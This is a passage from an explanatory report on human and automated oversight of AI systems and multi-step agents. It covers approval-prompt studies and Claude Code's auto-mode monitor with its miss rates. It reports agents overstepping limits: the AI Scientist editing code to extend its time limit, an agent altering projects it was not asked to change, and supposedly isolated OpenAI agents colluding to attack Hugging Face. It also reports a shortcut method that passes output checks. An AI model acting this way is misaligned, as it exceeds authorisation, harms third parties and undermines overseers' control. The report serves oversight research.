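The EDPS agrees with much of this diagnosis but wants to keep human oversight as the main safeguard and improve it. Its report lists twelve assumptions it considers mistaken, each with an example.

| Mistaken assumption | EDPS's example |
|---|---|
| Systems operate only in the conditions they were designed for | A Tesla that failed to detect a white truck in 2016 |
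| Systems hand over unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, which missed serious conditions |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | A reoffending score used by police in Durham, England |
| Operators have the authority to decide | The algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
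| People and machines work better together | The Boeing 737 MAX |
| Operators have suitable means to override | The Polish job centres |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | An experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe treatments |
| Operators know what to do | A risk score for partner violence in the Basque Country |
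| Operators are able to do it | The Tempe crash |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt |

The list is useful for checking an oversight plan because each entry names something an organisation might take for granted. It is weaker as evidence, because EDPS selected cases that illustrate failure and one case can often illustrate several assumptions. The 737 MAX pilots, for instance, struggled to override the automation, so their case would fit the row on means to override at least as well. "Mistaken" also has to mean unsafe to rely on rather than always false, since the Allegheny workers did make up for some of their system's defects.

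EDPS recommends that organisations treat a decision as automated by default if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It describes checks including audits, reviews of sampled decisions, and feedback from the people affected. It also discusses "institutionalised distrust", which means designing the process on the assumption that overseers can fail too. Reviewing sampled decisions is the most direct way to fill the gap in the logs, as long as the sample includes outputs the overseers accepted.

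Green would go further and require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had a chance to review this justification and a democratic process had approved it. Public review would show whether the agency had tried to measure how many errors its caseworkers catch, though it couldn't provide that measurement itself.

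Laux and Ruschemeier propose a less drastic change within the AI Act. They want the technical standards that will spell out its requirements to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to use measures that work. The proposal depends on the quality of that research, which is still inconclusive about many of the remedies.

For clinical AI, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) criticises official guidance for demanding human oversight while seldom saying when people should step in or how a hospital could check that their oversight works. It proposes that health systems audit whether the clinician and the model err on the same cases. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no diagnoses. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of cases, and the clinician will disagree with nine in ten of the model's errors. If half of the model's errors are also hers,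 both will be wrong on 5% of cases, and she will agree with half of the model's errors.

A hospital could measure this overlap by having clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, in cases where the correct diagnosis later becomes known. In 1,000 such cases, it would expect about 10 shared errors in the first situation and 50 in the second, a difference that is easy to detect. The audit would show how many of the model's errors clinicians could notice. The hospital would also have to record their final decisions to learn whether they overrule the model when they could notice an error, and how often they overrule it when it is right.

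## Can a person oversee an AI agent that acts in many steps?

A radiologist can correct a model's output before a surgeon acts on it. An AI agent gives people less opportunity to do this, because it pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools, with little human input between them. If a programmer asks a coding agent to stop a booking system from taking double bookings, the agent may read files, run commands and change code, choosing each step based on the result of the last. By the time it reports success, it may also have deleted customer records. Its overseer therefore has to judge the agent's steps as well as the result, and has to do so while the agent is still working.

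Even a reliable agent is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long task. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are unrelated, a run of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no error. The agent may correct some errors, but it may also base later steps on those it doesn't correct.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The agent can misread the goal when planning, or depart from a good plan when carrying it out. In the booking example, it might plan to delete every second booking by the same customer, or it might plan correctly but work on the live database instead of a test copy. Passi and Singh also cite the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. When its experiments ran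 past the researchers' time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

An overseer has to notice such departures before she can correct them. But Passi and Singh found that developers of the agents they observed focused on letting users intervene, and sometimes on giving them control. The developers did less to help users understand the agent and see what it was doing. Asking the user to confirm an action often takes less design work than presenting the agent's actions clearly.

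### A correct result from a wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin of error, so it would have passed a check of the output alone.

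The researchers examined how the agent had reached its results and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose an agent has to find the average speed of a group of five flies, which individually average 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second. If it uses only the third fly, it gets the correct answer of 10, but if it uses only the first, it gets 6. Checking the answer exposes this bad method only in the second case. If a single fly has a one in five chance of matching the group average, an agent that picks one at random will pass the check on three separate groups only once in 125 attempts. Testers can therefore catch the shortcut by repeating the task on new data, but a scientist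 who uses the agent for real work can't, because she doesn't have the correct averages.

In another task, the agent has to label when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging through the air. Tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent calculates the leg's speed from these positions, smooths out the noise, and labels the leg as swinging when the speed is above a threshold. It also has to line up the result with a second file that shows when the fly is walking, because the labels are misleading when the fly is grooming or standing still.

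Python counts from 0 and MATLAB counts from 1. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code runs without an error message, and the plots can still look plausible. If a leg alternates between swinging for ten frames and standing for ten, one label in ten is wrong. A scientist measuring the share of time the leg spends in the air will still get the right answer, but one measuring exactly when the foot lands will be off by one frame every time.

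These cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh chose them to illustrate problems with oversight. The cases show that such errors can pass a reasonable check, but not how often agents make them.

### Limits, monitoring and review

An overseer can set limits before a run, monitor the agent during it, or review the run afterwards.

| | Limits set beforehand | Monitoring during the run | Review afterwards |
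|---|---|---|---|
| What she can see | The goal and perhaps a plan | The steps so far | The result and any record of the steps |
| What she can still change | The task, the agent's tools and its access | The remaining steps | The result, if its effects are reversible, and later runs |
| Where it breaks down | She can't foresee every error | The agent acts faster than she can follow | The record is too long, or the harm is already done |

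Many people combine ways of overseeing an agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of those who answered the questions on oversight, 50.5% set limits in advance, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents, and 52.3% checked the result at the end. But 40.2% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

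The full record of an agent's actions can be too long to review. Passi and Singh describe an example from a 2025 study by Epperson and colleagues, in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, the log takes half an hour to read, probably longer than looking up the answer. The user could ask the agent for a summary, but the summary may not match what it did, as with other written reasoning. Many users also don't keep a record. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

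An overseer who monitors an agent as it works also gets too much information, and has to keep up with the agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can recognise a misunderstanding because they know what they wanted, but they may need to understand the whole system to recognise a dangerous command.

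Limits on an agent, such as restricting it to one folder or capping its computing time, work without anyone watching. But an agent can stay within its limits and still do the wrong thing. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Restricting the agent in the biology laboratory to certain folders would not have stopped it from using a single fly.

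A user can also prevent errors by giving more detailed instructions. The biology team debated how much of the method to include in its test instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to fill in more of the method itself, which exposed its wrong assumptions, while detailed instructions risked giving away the solution. Revealing the solution is not a problem in ordinary work, but a user who has to spell out every step saves little by delegating the task.

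People also hesitate to commit to firm limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, and a second relied on automated review. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

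The group that set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). However, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The experiment therefore shows more about how reluctant people are to say "never" than about how well a firm limit works.

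### Why a plot can reveal more than a log

Ryo's first check on the leg-movement task was a plot of the left and right front leg tips over two seconds. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise while the other falls. If both lines rise together, something went wrong before the agent labelled anything. Someone who knows how flies walk can see this at a glance, without reading any code.

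The plot is useful because it compares the agent's work with a fact about flies that doesn't depend on the agent. A log only records the agent's steps, and it may look much the same whether or not the agent mixed up two legs. As with explanations of a single output, evidence is more useful the more it differs between right and wrong results. Suppose an agent mixes up the legs in 5% of runs, and the lines fail to alternate in 90% of those runs but in only 1% of correct ones. If the lines fail to alternate, the chance that the agent mixed up the legs rises from 5% to 83%. If they do alternate, it falls to about 0.5%.

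Each such plot tests for only some errors. This one can't reveal the one-frame shift, because the shift moves the labels and leaves the leg positions unchanged. To catch it, the researchers would need another reference, such as a few landings marked by hand in the video. They found the single fly by examining the agent's procedure, so they still need the record to find errors that nobody has designed a plot for.

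Passi and Singh argue that developers should display what an overseer needs to notice rather than whatever is easy to record. An agent could pause after calculating the leg positions, show the plot, and continue only once someone has looked at it. That would move the check from the end of the run to a point where the error is still easy to correct.

### What people do with approval prompts

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user can still stop the action at that point, but the prompt often gives too little information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine,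 but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, has published the largest set of figures on its users' behaviour. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% in August and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

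A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which is better evidence of how carefully they review. Users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

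In a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. After 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the run and stepping in. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, also says that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste.

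Independent figures are self-reported by users. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers don't contradict Anthropic's 97%, since someone can read every request and still approve nearly all of them.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or using the internet, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Developers who review code carefully may therefore still not check the agent's actions, and a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code. For four of the seven types, however, approval without close review was less common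 among developers who inspected the exact changes to the code.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't show why the groups differed, and its volunteers don't represent developers in general. Still, it gives employers little reason to expect that warning developers about past incidents will be enough to make them review actions closely.

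Anthropic tested how many dangerous actions people catch, which surveys and usage data don't show. It hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the decline in attention that psychologists have found in other monitoring tasks, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have reached the fiftieth prompt sooner.

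Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they did so about 3% of the time, the rate at which real users reject prompts, their sensitivity (d′) was around 0.8, well below the 1.9 of the overseer in the earlier examples. So they probably had trouble telling harmful commands from harmless ones, as well as approving too readily. They were working in a test environment, though, and might have checked more carefully if their own files had been at risk.

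The people in Yan's experiment who judged each action did much better. The published figures imply that they blocked about 60% of the overreach. The prompts they saw described actions such as sending a message or spending money, which are easier to understand than commands. Excessive actions were also common, at more than a third of the total, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. People tend to miss rare targets, so Anthropic's figure is probably closer to what happens when an agent seldom does anything dangerous.

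### An attack that its operator noticed late

An operator may also fail to notice that anything is wrong until an outsider reports it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it acted to contain them, according to the company's August report, "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report".

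That month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. A person who spent ten seconds on each message or file would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look through them all, but the attack lasted three days.

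The agents were supposed to be isolated, but the limits set beforehand failed, and monitoring didn't make up for this in time. OpenAI couldn't review what had happened until a week after the attack ended. A stop button would have helped little during those three days unless someone had known to press it.

### Automated monitors as an aid

A second AI model can check more actions than any person can. In Claude Code's "auto mode", this second model reviews actions in the user's place, blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and lets the rest proceed. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. As of version 2.1.283, it is the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

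The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but false justification can't affect its assessment. It also doesn't receive the content of files and web pages that the agent reads, where an attacker could hide instructions. However, these omissions sometimes prevent the monitor from determining where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent deletes a job with a certain number, for example, the monitor may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

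The monitor works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower check then clears most of these, so auto mode wrongly blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions. But it also clears some dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the share that got through rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true figure after both stages could be between about 9% and 30%.

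In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so in principle she could catch these misses.

The experiment with the 1,053 testers gives little support for this hope. The monitor blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. However, the commands were plainly dangerous and the project wasn't the testers' own, so the experiment didn't test whether users can recognise that an agent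 has misunderstood what they want.

A monitor may help people more by narrowing down what they review. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor misses 17% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It then blocks 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. An overseer who reviews only the blocked actions judges about 480 instead of 100,000, and about one in six is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Both changes should make it easier to stay attentive.

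The other 17 dangerous actions are now harder to find, because nobody expects to see them. They are among about 99,500 approved actions, and a random sample of 1,000 would have an 84% chance of containing none of them. To find out how often the monitor misses dangerous actions, its operator has to plant some in a safe test environment, much as an employer would plant errors to test an overseer.

Outside testers can help with this. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then made changes that cut the monitor's miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because an improved monitor can have new gaps, its operator has to test every version.

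Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, and another AI model graded the harm.

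All of these results come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in auto mode, although it publishes the monitor's failures and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In Yan's independent experiment, automated review blocked about 54% of the overreach by the same calculation, slightly less than the 60% that people blocked by judging each action. Yan tested a different system on everyday tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but Anthropic's 89% may not apply elsewhere.

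A monitor also can't settle every case by itself. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way to reach the goal. The new approach can be safer, or it can get around the user's wishes. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, then watched the agent continue without asking and couldn't tell whether it was still following the refusals. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

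The user then has to take over a run that she may not have followed for hours. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight handover, and note that it requires her to be aware enough of the situation to take control safely. A bare request to approve the next command doesn't give her that awareness. She needs to know what the agent was trying to do, what it has changed, and which changes she can still undo.
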